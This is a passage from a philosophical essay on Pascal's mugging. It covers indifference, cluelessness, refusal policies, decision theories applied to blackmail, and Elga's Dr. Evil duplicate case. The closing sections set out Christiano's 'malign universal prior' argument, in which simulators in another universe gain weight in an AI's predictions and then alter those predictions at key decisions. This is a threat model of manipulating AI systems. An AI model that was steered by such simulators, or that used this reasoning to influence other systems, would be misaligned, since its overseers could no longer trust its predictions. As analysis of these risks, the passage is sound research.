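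The philosopher James Lenman objected that the principle of indifference is false. Many others have rejected it because it gives contradictory answers when someone divides up the possibilities in different ways. Suppose a person knows only that someone will take a book from a shelf and that each book's cover is a single colour. If she divides the possibilities into red and not red, red gets a probability of one half. If she lists ten colours, red gets one tenth. Similarly, a listener in the alley who considers only beings that reward payment and beings that reward refusal will give each group a probability of one half. If she divides the first group into beings that reward generosity and beings that reward obedience, the probability of a being that rewards payment rises to two thirds, and the mugger's stakes are so large that this change would decide whether she should pay.

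Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted principle. Statistical reasoning in medicine usually starts from a flat prior, which applies the principle of indifference, and a person who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for accepting a doctor's estimate that she has a disease. Greaves concedes that nobody yet knows how to state the right restrictions. But she thinks we can recognise clear cases without stating them, and that the paired stories about the old woman are one such case. The stories differ only in which act leads to the dictator, and no evidence bears on that difference.

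This is a good defence of someone who types random letters or helps a stranger across the road, but it is harder to extend to the mugger. Greaves counts even an extremely unlikely effect as foreseeable when the agent's choice changes its probability in a definite way, and foreseeable effects go into the calculation at full value. So if paying makes the mugger's reward even slightly more likely, the listener can't appeal to indifference to leave it out.

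Greaves calls cases like the old woman's simple cluelessness and distinguishes them from complex cluelessness, to which indifference does not apply. In complex cluelessness, there are some reasons to think that the unforeseen consequences of one act tend to be much better, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Her example is a donation for bednets that protect children from malaria. There is good evidence that the nets save lives, but saving children also affects population size, and the consequences of that, good or bad, could be larger than the direct benefit. The arguments that the world has too many people don't mirror the arguments that it has too few, so a donor can't declare them equal just because she can't settle the dispute.

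*The Logic of Pascal's Wager* and its successors asked which god to bet on, but the mugging raises the question of which kind of ignorance the listener is in. When no mugger has appeared, her ignorance may often be of the simple kind, and the same might be true of her ignorance about unseen simulators with opposite wishes. But *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes. In any case, a mugger who has spoken to the listener, unlike the old woman, has made a claim about which act will bring the reward.

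### Whether the mugger's word counts

The reader of *Pascal's Mugging* who typed QWERTYUIOP also asked why refusing should make the killings more likely rather than less. Someone answered that the mugger had said so, and that people keep their word more often than they would by chance. A third reader objected that the mugger claims not to be a person in the usual sense, so facts about people may not apply to him, and that if this claim is false, he has opened with an outrageous lie for profit and nobody should trust him. The reply was that he would still be a thinking being, and that one would expect some positive link between what such beings say and what they do, though perhaps a weaker one than in humans.

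This argument doesn't require the mugger to be honest. Compare the hypothesis that he has magical powers and rewards people who pay with the hypothesis that he has magical powers and rewards people who refuse. Suppose the listener thought these equally likely before he spoke. If the first kind of being is just one per cent more likely than the second to offer a reward for payment, the mugger's offer changes the odds from 1:1 to 1.01:1. When the expected reward is around 10^20 times the payment, a difference of about one per cent is worth around 10^18 payments.

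The opposite possibilities would cancel out only if beings who reward refusal made the same offer exactly as often as beings who reward acceptance. Some beings who reward refusal might make it, for instance to see who resists temptation, but there is no reason to think the two frequencies would match to twenty decimal places.

The mugger's words matter more if the other remote outcomes cancel out. Those outcomes would probably outweigh anything he said if they were unbalanced, but when they cancel exactly, even very weak testimony is enough to break the tie.

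Hiller and Hasan reply that asking for a wallet is evidence against having vast powers. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that the mugger has superpowers and $M$ the fact that he is trying to get Pascal's wallet. Suppose that $P(S)$ is 10^-20, that a being with superpowers has one chance in a million of trying this on Pascal, and that an ordinary man has one chance in a thousand. By Bayes's theorem, $P(S \mid M)$ is then about 10^-23, so the attempt makes the mugger's powers a thousand times less probable. Hiller and Hasan conclude that his testimony should not increase Pascal's confidence in his claims, and that Pascal is no more likely to get bliss by giving up the wallet than by keeping it.

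The first conclusion is plausible, but the second does not follow from it. Let $t$ be the probability that a being with superpowers who has made this offer will reward Pascal if he pays, and $u$ the probability that the same being will reward him if he refuses. The mugger's contribution to the difference between the options is

$$N \times P(S \mid M) \times (t - u).$$

The request for a wallet reduces the second factor, but the options are equal only if the third factor is zero or some other remote possibility offsets the difference. With $N$ at 10^40, $P(S \mid M)$ at 10^-23, $t$ at 0.6 and $u$ at 0.4, paying gains 2 × 10^16 units. If Pascal became a billion times more sceptical, paying would still gain 20 million units, so he has to consider what a genuine mugger would do even if he is almost certain that this one is a fraud.

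Hiller and Hasan could also use the odd request to argue about $t$ and $u$. A being with unlimited powers who asks for a wallet presumably wants something other than the money. He may want to know whether Pascal gives in to strangers, and may reward Pascal for standing firm. This makes $u$ larger and $t$ smaller. But there is no reason it should make them exactly equal, and if $u$ is now larger than $t$, Pascal has the opposite problem, because a remote reward obliges him to refuse, whatever he loses by refusing.

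### Evidence on both sides

Duncan faces the same difficulty with the gods. The New Testament purports to be evidence for a god who favours Christians, while no scripture supports a god who favours sceptics. Duncan considers this evidence extremely weak, partly because the Gospels contradict one another and were written decades later by people who had not witnessed the events. But he recognises that even weak evidence would be enough, because $H$ magnifies any difference in probability. The unbeliever therefore loses unless something counts in favour of her god too.

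He finds it in a moral argument. The wager is meant for people who lack sufficient evidence for God's existence. It would be strange for a perfect god to withhold that evidence and then save only those who believed without it. Saving only those who declined to believe without it would also be strange, but it seems less preposterous, because the god would at least be rewarding a virtue. Duncan thinks that each god has at most a small fraction of a one per cent chance of existing. Scripture supports the god who rewards belief, while the moral argument supports the other, and he doubts that anyone could tell whether the balance favours either by 0.001 per cent. He concludes that the wager is indeterminate, which is a weaker claim than that the two gods cancel out.

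The mugger's listener can reason in the same way. What the mugger says favours paying, and his odd interest in a wallet may favour refusing. These are different kinds of evidence and there is no obvious way to weigh them against each other, so her position is closer to complex cluelessness than to the case of the old woman. This seems a more accurate account of the mugging than saying that the two possibilities cancel exactly, but it gives less support to someone who wants to refuse. As Greaves says, no plausible principle requires equal confidence in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

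Greaves explores the idea that a person in complex cluelessness should have a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The listener's set might include some functions on which paying makes the reward one per cent more likely, and others on which refusing makes it one per cent more likely. If the expected reward is about 10^20 times the payment, paying is better than refusing by about 10^18 times the payment on the first kind of function, and worse by about the same amount on the second.

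What she may do then depends on the rule for acting on such a set. The liberal rule that Greaves describes permits an act unless some other act has a higher expected value on every function in the set, so she may either pay or refuse. A restrictive rule forbids any act that has a lower expected value than an alternative on even one function, which rules out both options.

The liberal rule doesn't require the listener to pay the mugger, but it permits her to, even though most people think paying is a mistake. The amount makes almost no difference. She could hand over her house as well as the five dollars, because the functions that favour paying would still favour it by an enormous margin.

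## Refusing as a policy, because payers attract muggers

The replies so far concern whether a single payment is worth making. A strategic reply is that being known to pay is a mistake, whatever one payment might be worth. If a listener hands over her house because of a story she can't check, other people can exploit her with the same story.

In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, one reader argued that even if the listener is almost certain the mugger is lying, the expected number of deaths is still unimaginably large. Another replied that if he reasoned like this, "anyone can yank my chain" by making unfounded claims about big enough numbers, and that once word got around he would have no acceptable outcomes left. His reply points to a harm that the calculation omits, without disputing the multiplication, and its strength depends on how large that harm is.

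### A demand for everything

The mugger has no reason to stop at five dollars. If the listener keeps the same probability $p$ that he will carry out his threat, however large the threatened harm $N$ is, he can demand anything worth less to her than $pN$ by making $N$ large enough. Suppose $p$ is 10^-20 and she values the rest of her life at 10^12 times as much as the five dollars. He can then demand that she spend the rest of her life working for whatever he wants, if he threatens a harm more than 10^32 times as bad as losing the five dollars.

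Someone who gives in to such threats can be turned against the first mugger by a second, who threatens even more deaths if she obeys the first. She will switch again when a third makes a larger threat, so her actions depend on who has made the largest threat so far. The muggers don't have to meet her, either. One radio broadcast could make the same demand of everyone like her within range.

Even a mugger with real powers has an incentive to exaggerate them. Another commenter on *Pascal’s Mugging* suggested that someone who could kill enough people to justify a five-dollar payment would do better to claim ten times as many victims and ask for ten dollars. The number he names is therefore weak evidence of what he can do.

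### Mugging for profit

Suppose a fraud spends ten cents' worth of time on each attempt and gets five dollars from anyone who pays. If a fraction $f$ of his targets pay, his average profit per attempt, in dollars, is

$$5f - 0.10.$$

This is positive when $f$ is above 0.02, so mugging is profitable once more than 2 per cent of targets comply.

The effect of one person's rule on the number of demands she meets depends on what muggers know about her. In a town of 1,000 people where 30 pay and muggers cannot tell payers from refusers, a mugger might spend $100 to approach everyone and collect $150. If one payer starts refusing, his profit drops from $50 to $45, so he still approaches everyone. She saves five dollars each time but hears as many stories as before. The mugger's profit disappears only when ten payers start refusing, and then the whole town benefits.

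Suppose muggers share records of who has paid. They approach only the 30 payers, which costs three dollars and still brings in $150. They leave refusers alone, however many of their neighbours pay, so each person's own rule determines how many demands she faces. A mugger who visits the same payer every day spends $36.50 a year and takes $1,825.

A listener can deter frauds without refusing every time. If muggers know that she pays one time in 100, at random, each attempt costs them ten cents and brings in five cents on average. Someone who accepted the mugger's arithmetic would want to pay occasionally like this, since one hundredth of a vast expected reward is still vast. Larger demands have to be refused more often, because a mugger who asks for $5,000 makes a profit if more than one target in 50,000 pays.

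All this follows from ordinary reasoning about consequences, since paying today causes more demands tomorrow and the listener should count them. But they count against paying only if the later payments bring nothing in return. Bostrom's Pascal expects 100 happy days in exchange for a wallet worth one such day, so he should welcome more muggers for as long as he has wallets to give. The model gives him some reason to be more sceptical, because a town full of payers attracts frauds, but the mugger can make up for that by promising more. The model is more useful to someone who already thinks the promise worthless, because it explains why she shouldn't hand over five dollars just to get rid of the mugger.

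### When the mugger can predict the answer

A mugger may also predict how someone will respond before he makes any demand. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares modelling how another agent decides to judging that agent by reputation. A mugger who models people accurately and threatens only those he expects to pay will never threaten someone who would refuse.

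Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a case they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1 million to each of them, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself. She predicts the victim's response perfectly, and starts the program only if she predicts payment. The victim then receives a letter saying that the program is running. Whether he should pay depends on which theory of choice is right:

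- Causal decision theory recommends the act that causes the best results, and treats everything the act cannot affect as fixed.
- Evidential decision theory recommends the act that the agent would be most pleased to learn he had chosen.
- Functional decision theory recommends the answer that would be best if his decision procedure gave it wherever that procedure operates, including in an accurate prediction of him.
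- Updateless decision theory recommends choosing the best rule for responding to every possible observation, before taking account of the actual one, and then following that rule.

Under the first two theories, the victim should pay. The program is already running, so he can lose $1,000 by paying or $1 million by refusing. The blackmailer sent the letter because she foresaw this reasoning. An agent who follows either theory would have paid beforehand for a way to commit himself to refusing.

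Under functional decision theory, he should refuse. If his decision procedure leads him to pay, the blackmailer predicts this and he loses $1,000, but if it leads him to refuse, she predicts that and never starts the program. The comparison still applies once he has the letter, because a perfect predictor would not have sent it to someone who was going to refuse.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows that causal decision theory gives different advice at different times. In its example, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost him and a share-trading program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. Someone who follows causal decision theory would build a program that refuses, because the researcher won't release the virus if he expects a refusal. But once he has released it, the same theory recommends paying. Updateless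 decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict by having the program follow the rule that was best before the virus appeared.

Evidential decision theory has a further weakness. Suppose a trading program assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts perfectly whether the program would pay him $100 million if it received a certain message. He sends the message only if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is a scandal and the program wouldn't. The message explains all this.

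A program that follows evidential decision theory pays because paying would be a sign that there is no scandal, even though it does nothing to prevent one. The researcher then collects $100 million in the 99.6 per cent of cases where there was no scandal, which raises the program's expected loss from $600,000 to just over $100 million. A program that follows any of the other three theories refuses.

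### How accurate the prediction must be

Predictors make mistakes, so a refuser may still receive a threat. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of refusers. Refusing then costs an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, which is less than the $1,000 that a payer always loses. The agent should therefore refuse even after the letter arrives, when refusing will cost him $1 million.

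If the error rate rises above 0.1 per cent, he should pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011 per cent as a rate at which he pays, but on their own method refusing would then cost only $110, so they probably meant 0.11.) In general, if the demand is $d$, the threatened harm is $D$ and the error rate is $\varepsilon$, refusing is the better rule when

$$\varepsilon D < d.$$

The mugger's threats fail this test. Suppose the harm he threatens is 10^40 times as bad as losing the payment, and the listener thinks there is a one in 10^20 chance that his powers are real. If genuine muggers mistakenly threaten a fraction $\varepsilon$ of refusers, the expected harm from a rule of refusing is $10^{20}\varepsilon$ times as bad as losing the payment. Refusing is therefore better than paying once only if $\varepsilon$ is below one in 10^20. If being a payer would bring her a million demands, the limit rises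 to one in 10^14, but she still could not have evidence for a predictor nearly that accurate. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, no realistic error rate is low enough. So Yudkowsky and Soares show how to resist ordinary blackmail, but their calculation seems to favour paying Pascal's mugger.

Refusal also discourages a fraud much less than it discourages the blackmailer. The blackmailer gains $1,000 if her victim pays and loses $1 million if he doesn't, so a threat is worth making only if she is more than 99.9 per cent sure of payment. A fraud in the alley loses ten cents when someone refuses and never has to carry anything out, so a 3 per cent chance of payment is enough for him.

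It is also unclear how often people face a real predictor outside these stories. Yudkowsky and Soares think such problems are common. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* disagrees, partly because people's reactions usually give them away through ordinary cause and effect. If a mugger sees weakness in his target's face, her earlier lack of resolve caused the expression, and refusing later can't change what he saw. Resolving beforehand to refuse would have made her look firmer, and causal decision theory also recommends doing so, as long as she thinks of it in time.

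### Threats and offers

A threat, if carried out, leaves the listener worse off than if the mugger had never approached her, while an offer, if kept, leaves her better off. An expected-utility calculation gives the same value to paying five dollars whether the payment stops the mugger from killing a given number of people or saves that many people from some other danger. But the difference matters a great deal to a listener who is known to refuse, because she loses nothing if a mugger foresees her refusal and makes no threat, but misses the gain if he foresees it and makes no offer.

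Parfit's hitchhiker illustrates this. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* explains that a causal decision theorist would refuse to pay once in town, because paying would cost her $1,000 and change nothing else. The driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert. A functional decision theorist compares what happens to people who pay with what happens to people who refuse. That comparison leads her to refuse blackmail, but here it leads her to pay, so she gets the ride.

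| Theory | Blackmailer's letter | Message about the scandal | Fare for the ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Evidential | pay | pay | refuse |
| Functional | refuse | refuse | pay |
| Updateless | refuse | refuse | pay |

Yudkowsky's 2007 mugger makes a threat, while Bostrom's makes an offer. By Pascal's own figures, each wallet he hands to Bostrom's mugger brings him an expected net gain of 99 happy days, which a policy of refusing would give up every time. A listener who refuses threats but accepts good offers would turn away Yudkowsky's mugger and pay Bostrom's. Most people want a reason to refuse both, and this policy gives them a reason to refuse only the threat.

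Muggers can also make threats hard to distinguish from offers of help. A mugger can claim that somebody else is about to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people and offer to prevent it for five dollars, instead of threatening to kill them himself. The listener may suspect that he arranged the danger, which would make the offer a threat, but she has no way to find out.

The case for refusing as a policy is weaker when the mugger doesn't ask for money. *mhampton's shortform* describes a "reverse-mugging" in which a stranger tells Pascal about an apple tree in a park. The apples are worth five dollars to Pascal, and nobody will stop him taking them. But the stranger says he is a lord of the Matrix, claims the apples as his own, and threatens to create and kill 3↑↑↑3 people if Pascal takes any. If Pascal obeys, he loses the apples, but the stranger collects no money. On the ten-cent model, nobody would tell this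 story for profit, so Pascal has less reason to think that obeying will attract imitators, and less reason to dismiss the stranger as a fraud. The stranger may still be a crank, or he may just want people to leave the apples alone.

### Threateners whom refusal does not deter

A rule of refusing helps only against people who take it into account. Some threateners enjoy hurting people, some wrongly expect everyone to give in, and some never learn their victim's rule. In ordinary life it can be sensible to pay them. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* imagines two unrelated robbers approaching a victim at the same moment, one with a home-made pistol and the other apparently unarmed. The unarmed robber claims to have a friend nearby with a sniper's rifle, and the armed one refuses to shoot him. Neither the victim nor the armed robber can check the claim, but it would be rash to dismiss it. A rule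 against paying on any unverified threat would be too broad, so the victim still has to decide which threats are credible enough to take seriously.

In the alley case, a policy of refusing mostly deters frauds, who respond to incentives but can't kill anybody outside the Matrix. All the expected deaths come from genuine muggers, whom the policy may not deter. As Hiller and Hasan observed, a being with such powers has little need for money, so it may not care which victims are profitable.

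A defender of refusal can reply that payers face vast dangers too. If paying attracts even a few more genuine muggers, one of them may ask for more than the payer has left, or two may make demands that she can't satisfy together. Let $R$ be the probability that a genuine mugger kills $N$ people if her rule is to refuse, and $Q$ the probability if her rule is to pay. If payers make $m$ payments of $c$ each, refusing is the better rule when

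$$N(R - Q) < mc.$$

This reply is more promising than counting lost five-dollar notes, because it compares one vast stake with another. If $Q$ is greater than $R$, the listener should refuse even if she accepts the mugger's arithmetic. But she would need to know that $Q$ is greater, or very nearly so. With $N$ equal to 10^40 payments and $m$ equal to a million, $R$ can exceed $Q$ by no more than 10^-34 if refusing is to be the right choice. She needs the same precision as someone who claims that opposite muggers cancel out, and she can't get an estimate of either probability from the ten-cent model.

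A one-off threat makes her position worse. If the mugger convinces her that no one else will ever make such a threat or learn what she did, paying attracts nobody, and she can't appeal to future muggings. Even if she did expect a million more, at five dollars each, the $5 million cost would be trivial beside a small chance of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths. She could still refuse because she thinks the threat depends on her rule, but that reason works only if the mugger predicts refusals almost without error.

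### Races to commit first

Muggers can adopt rules too. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins if the other can still steer, but they crash if both throw theirs away. A mugger who has bound himself to carry out his threats, whatever the listener's rule, is like a driver who has thrown away the wheel. If he binds himself before she commits to refusing, her commitment comes too late to deter him.

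Updateless reasoning does not end this race. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that each side avoids adapting to the other's demand so as not to be exploited, so neither side's firmness influences the other. A mugger who expects most people to give in may commit to his threats, while a listener who expects most muggers to back down commits to refusing. Both rules are sensible given those expectations, but the listener refuses and the mugger carries out the threat. The essay adds that an agent who won't adjust its own policy has little reason to be confident that the other side will adjust. Even someone who can't respond to threats at all, like the man in Parfit's story who makes himself irrational to stop a robber coercing him, is safe only if the threatener notices in time.

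Causal decision theorists can also bind themselves to refuse before anyone predicts what they will do. According to the essay, this is consistent with their theory, since the commitment causes the prediction. But the commitment may come too late. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail, the researcher has a copy of the trading program's original code. The program can still rewrite itself to refuse before he decides whether to release the virus, but he bases his prediction on what the original code would lead it to do.

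If the program follows causal decision theory, it won't rewrite itself, because a change made now cannot affect the copy. If it is certain that the copy would not make the change, it expects the researcher to release the virus whatever it does. It would then rather pay $100 million than lose $150 million, so it would give up as much as $49 million to avoid being rewritten. Choosing the best rule in advance isn't enough if the program still counts only causal effects. It must also recognise that the copy will reach the same conclusion. It then makes the change, and the researcher foresees this and leaves it alone. A listener might adopt the same rule towards beings who simulate her before threatening her, but she would then have to consider whether she is the simulation.

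### Remote possibilities without a mugger

A policy of refusing works by changing what muggers do, so it doesn't help when there is no mugger. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky asks whether he should worry less about the fate of humanity than about some very improbable "Unseen Magical Prankster" who takes the post literally. The prankster has made no demand and may not want anything, so ignoring him gives him no reason to stop. Nor does it make him less likely to exist. A commenter in *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* said that a vulnerable listener could mug herself, and refusing wouldn't deter that either, because no mugger would lose profits.

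Refusing on principle does not make natural dangers less likely. A town that refuses to prepare for an unlikely meteor faces the same risk of being hit. A donor who turns down every long shot, such as research into computing with positronium, gives up whatever chance of success they had without protecting herself from anyone. She may be right to turn one down, but her reason needs to concern the probabilities or the value of the outcome.

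Calculating the value of whole policies instead of single acts doesn't help either. In some remote hypotheses an unseen being rewards people who always pay, and in others it rewards people who always refuse, so the agent has to include both when she compares the two policies. De Blanc's 2009 theorem shows that the expected utility of a policy can fail to converge, just as that of a single act can. If it does, she can't establish by maximising expected utility that refusing is the better policy. She must first limit her utilities or her probabilities, and a strict enough limit would justify refusing the mugger without considering policies at all.

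## Whether an agent should think it may be a copy run by a hostile modeller

A person who resolves to refuse the demands of beings that simulate her has to consider whether she is a simulation herself. If a modeller runs copies that share her memories and experiences, neither she nor the copies can tell who is the original. This is self-locating uncertainty, in which a person may know everything about what the world contains and still not know which of its inhabitants she is. A hostile modeller can exploit this by threatening only the copies, because the original then has a reason to obey in case she is one of them.

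### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2004) imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force (PDF), which never sends false or misleading messages, tells him in a message that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup is reading the same message and having exactly the same experiences. If Dup acts within ten minutes as if he were deactivating the battlestation and surrendering, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

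The PDF has no way to harm Dr. Evil, and he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. Elga thinks that even if Dr. Evil had decided beforehand to ignore any threat of this kind, he should change his mind once he has read the message. He knows that two people are in the state he is in now, so he should be equally confident that he is Dup and that he is Dr. Evil. His plans are not worth that risk of torture, so he should surrender.

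Dr. Evil can't use his memories of growing up as Dr. Evil to rule out being Dup, because Dup has the same memories and is misled by them. Elga compares this to the case of O'Leary, who is in the boot of his car overnight. O'Leary knows that he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, the fact that he doesn't remember an earlier waking gives him no reason to think it is 1:00, because he wouldn't remember one at 2:00 either.

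Under Elga's principle of indifference, a person should give equal credence to two predicaments that feel exactly the same and belong to the same possible world, differing only in who she is or what time it is. Without the same-world condition, everyone would have to be as confident of being a brain in a vat as of leading an ordinary life, which Elga calls absurd. Under the principle, a person has to worry about being a brain in a vat only if she believes that her world contains such brains and that they feel as she does now. Elga recalls a story by Hartry Field in which a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices the label "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats" on the program that feeds them their experiences.

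Elga's argument for exactly equal credence concerns a man called Al. Researchers copy Al while he sleeps. They also toss a biased coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads, which has no effect on the copying. Al and the duplicate wake up in indistinguishable states, and Elga argues that Al should then accept three claims:

1. The probability of heads is 10 per cent.
2. Given that he is Al, the probability of heads is still 10 per cent.
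3. Given that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, the probability of heads is still 10 per cent.

Claim 2 makes "tails and Al" nine times as probable as "heads and Al". Claim 3 makes "tails and duplicate" nine times as probable as "heads and Al" too. If the coin landed tails, he is therefore as likely to be one as the other, and claim 1 settles the remaining figures:

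| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tails | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Claim 3 is the controversial one. To defend it, Elga changes the experiment so that only one person wakes, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails, while the other stays in a coma. If the person who wakes trusts his memories of being Al, he will be sure that the coin landed heads. The night before, Al gave heads only a 10 per cent chance, yet he could have predicted that whoever woke would be sure of it. Elga concludes that the person who wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a 10 per cent chance.

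### Whether the odds are even

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) object that this argument is circular, because what Elga assumes about one of his thought experiments is justified only for someone who already accepts the principle of indifference. A short calculation for the coma case supports them. Let $a$ be the credence that the person who wakes would give to being Al if he left aside the fact that he is the one awake. Then

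$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{awake}) = \frac{0.1a}{0.1a + 0.9(1-a)}.$$

This is 10 per cent only if $a$ is one half, so he learns nothing about the coin only if he was indifferent to begin with. If he would have been 90 per cent sure of being Al, his credence in heads should rise to 50 per cent, because Al wakes only after heads.

Weatherson (2005) objects in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* that principles of indifference usually confuse risk with uncertainty and tend to become incoherent in paradoxical cases. A gambler betting on a fair coin faces a risk, since he knows the chance of heads. Dr. Evil knows of no process that had an even chance of making him Dr. Evil or Dup, so a credence of exactly one half seems to imply more knowledge than he has. But it is not clear what should replace Elga's principle. Bostrom, in *The Epistemological Mystique of Self-Locating Belief*, finds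 paradoxical results in each of three models for reasoning about one's own location.

These objections damage the figure of one half more than they damage the case for surrender. Let $q$ be Dr. Evil's credence that he is Dup, $H$ the difference for him between torture and good treatment, and $V$ what he loses by surrendering if he is Dr. Evil. If he cares only about himself, he should surrender when

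$$qH > (1-q)V.$$

At even odds, $H$ only has to be greater than $V$. If he thinks there is one chance in ten that he is Dup, $H$ has to be more than nine times $V$, which is still plausible for torture. He would be safe from every such threat only if he were certain that he is Dr. Evil, and that certainty is hard to justify when he knows that someone with exactly the same evidence is wrong about being Dr. Evil.

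### Adding copies instead of arrows

If the PDF makes $n$ duplicates instead of one, Dr. Evil's credence that he is the original should be $1/(n+1)$ under Elga's principle. With 99 duplicates, that credence is 1 per cent, and with 999,999 it is one in a million.

Pascal's mugger raises the stakes while the probability of his story stays fixed. The PDF instead threatens Dr. Evil with a fixed harm, the torture of one person, and raises the probability that the threat applies to him. That probability can't exceed 1, but if it reached 1, the threat would be as serious as if the PDF had captured him.

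Several replies to the mugger therefore fail against the PDF. A ceiling on utility doesn't help, because one person's torture is well below any sensible limit. Dr. Evil can't dismiss the threat as too improbable either. Hanson's leverage penalty doesn't apply, because each duplicate controls only what happens to himself.

Dr. Evil has an unusual problem in that he knows the PDF is telling the truth. Suppose instead that a stranger claims to have made $n$ duplicates of a listener, and she gives this a credence of $r$. Elga's principle divides her credence only between predicaments in the same possible world, so her credence that she is a duplicate is

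$$\frac{rn}{n+1},$$

which is always less than $r$. If she thinks the stranger has one chance in 10^20 of telling the truth, he can't frighten her by claiming to have made more duplicates.

She loses this protection if she also favours possible worlds in proportion to how many people in them are in her state. Her credence that she is a duplicate is then

$$\frac{rn}{1+rn}.$$

With $r$ at 10^-20 and $n$ at 10^22, this is about 99 per cent. The stranger can now overcome any doubt by naming a larger number, just as the mugger does.

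Elga is uneasy about his conclusion because he doesn't like the idea that the fate of the Earth should depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state as his own, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. On reading the message, he would have been confident that he was one of them and refused to surrender. But the PDF could have made thousands of brains to torture if they didn't surrender, and Dr. Evil could have replied with millions.

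### Simulators inside the universal prior

A modeller may not need to send a message. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior is "malign". An agent that used this prior for important predictions might give a lot of weight to the hypothesis that someone with their own aims was simulating it.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument by asking how a program might predict what a person will type next. The program could simulate her and her surroundings, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and output what she types in their simulation. The universal prior gives more weight to shorter programs, however long they take to run. A program for a whole universe may be shorter than one for a single room, because the universe may have started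 in a simple state and the room did not. A program for the other universe may be shorter still if that universe has simpler laws.

Xu compares this to an invented programming language in which programmers have to type almost every letter ten times. The language includes a command that runs ordinary Python code, so the shortest way to write nearly any program is to use that command and write the rest in Python. If the invented language had security features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them.

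The inhabitants of the other universe may want to influence decisions in ours. If their simulation predicts our observations accurately for a long time, the program that contains them keeps its weight while less accurate programs lose theirs. They can then alter the simulation at a moment that matters to them to change the prediction. A program that is accurate at first and misleading later need not be longer than one that stays accurate, because it only has to specify the laws of a universe in which such beings evolve, and they work out the strategy for themselves.

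Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. In a suitable programming language, the rules take about six bytes. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take eight more, and a rule for reading off the predictions another two. The total is 16 bytes, and Xu thinks 10 to 1,000 is a reasonable range. Describing the circumstances of an important decision made with the universal prior would take about a million bytes, so describing another universe first adds very little to the total length. These figures are guesses, and the eight bytes for the starting pattern are a particularly bold guess because nobody has found a small pattern from which intelligent life develops.

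The simulators can also concentrate on the agents they most want to influence. If they care about between one in a million and one in a billion of the universes they might try to predict, and about one in 1,000 of the decisions in those universes, Xu estimates they can give those decisions 10^9 to 10^12 times as much weight. That would make up for 30 to 40 extra bits in their program.

### Predictoria and Adversaria

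Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, describes two universes, Predictoria and Adversaria. An agent in Predictoria uses the universal prior to make predictions. A civilisation in Adversaria wants to influence Predictoria, so it runs simulations of it from the point of view of important decision makers and intervenes just after they decide. If the agent in Predictoria thinks it may be in one of these simulations, it has a reason to do what the simulators want.

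Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai of the shortest programs for the two hypotheses. Let $K(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $x$, and $K(x \mid y)$ its length when $y$ is already available. The program for the real Predictoria takes about

$$K(L) + K(S_P \mid L) + K(R_P \mid \dots)$$

bits, and the program for a simulation takes about

$$K(L) + K(S_A \mid L) + K(R_A \mid \dots).$$

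$L$ stands for the laws of physics, $S_P$ and $S_A$ for the starting conditions of Predictoria and Adversaria, and $R_P$ and $R_A$ for pointers that pick out the observer from everything else in the universe. The dots stand for whatever the program has already specified.

Dai assumes for simplicity that both universes have the same laws, so the terms for the laws are equal. The starting conditions may be about equally simple, because the program for Adversaria doesn't have to describe its civilisation, computers or plans, which all develop from the starting conditions. The result then depends mainly on the pointers.

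Suppose the laws take 500 bits, the starting conditions take 100 for Predictoria and 120 for Adversaria, and the pointers take 300 for the real Predictoria and 250 for the simulation. The real Predictoria then takes 900 bits and the simulation 870, so the simulation has about a billion (2^30) times as much weight. If the pointer to the simulation takes 40 bits more, the simulation has only about a thousandth of the weight of the real Predictoria, and nobody knows any of these lengths to within 40 bits.

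Dai also supposes that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, each with about the same weight as the real Predictoria, so together they would have a trillion times its weight. A commenter under the essay denies that running a trillion simulations multiplies the weight by a trillion.

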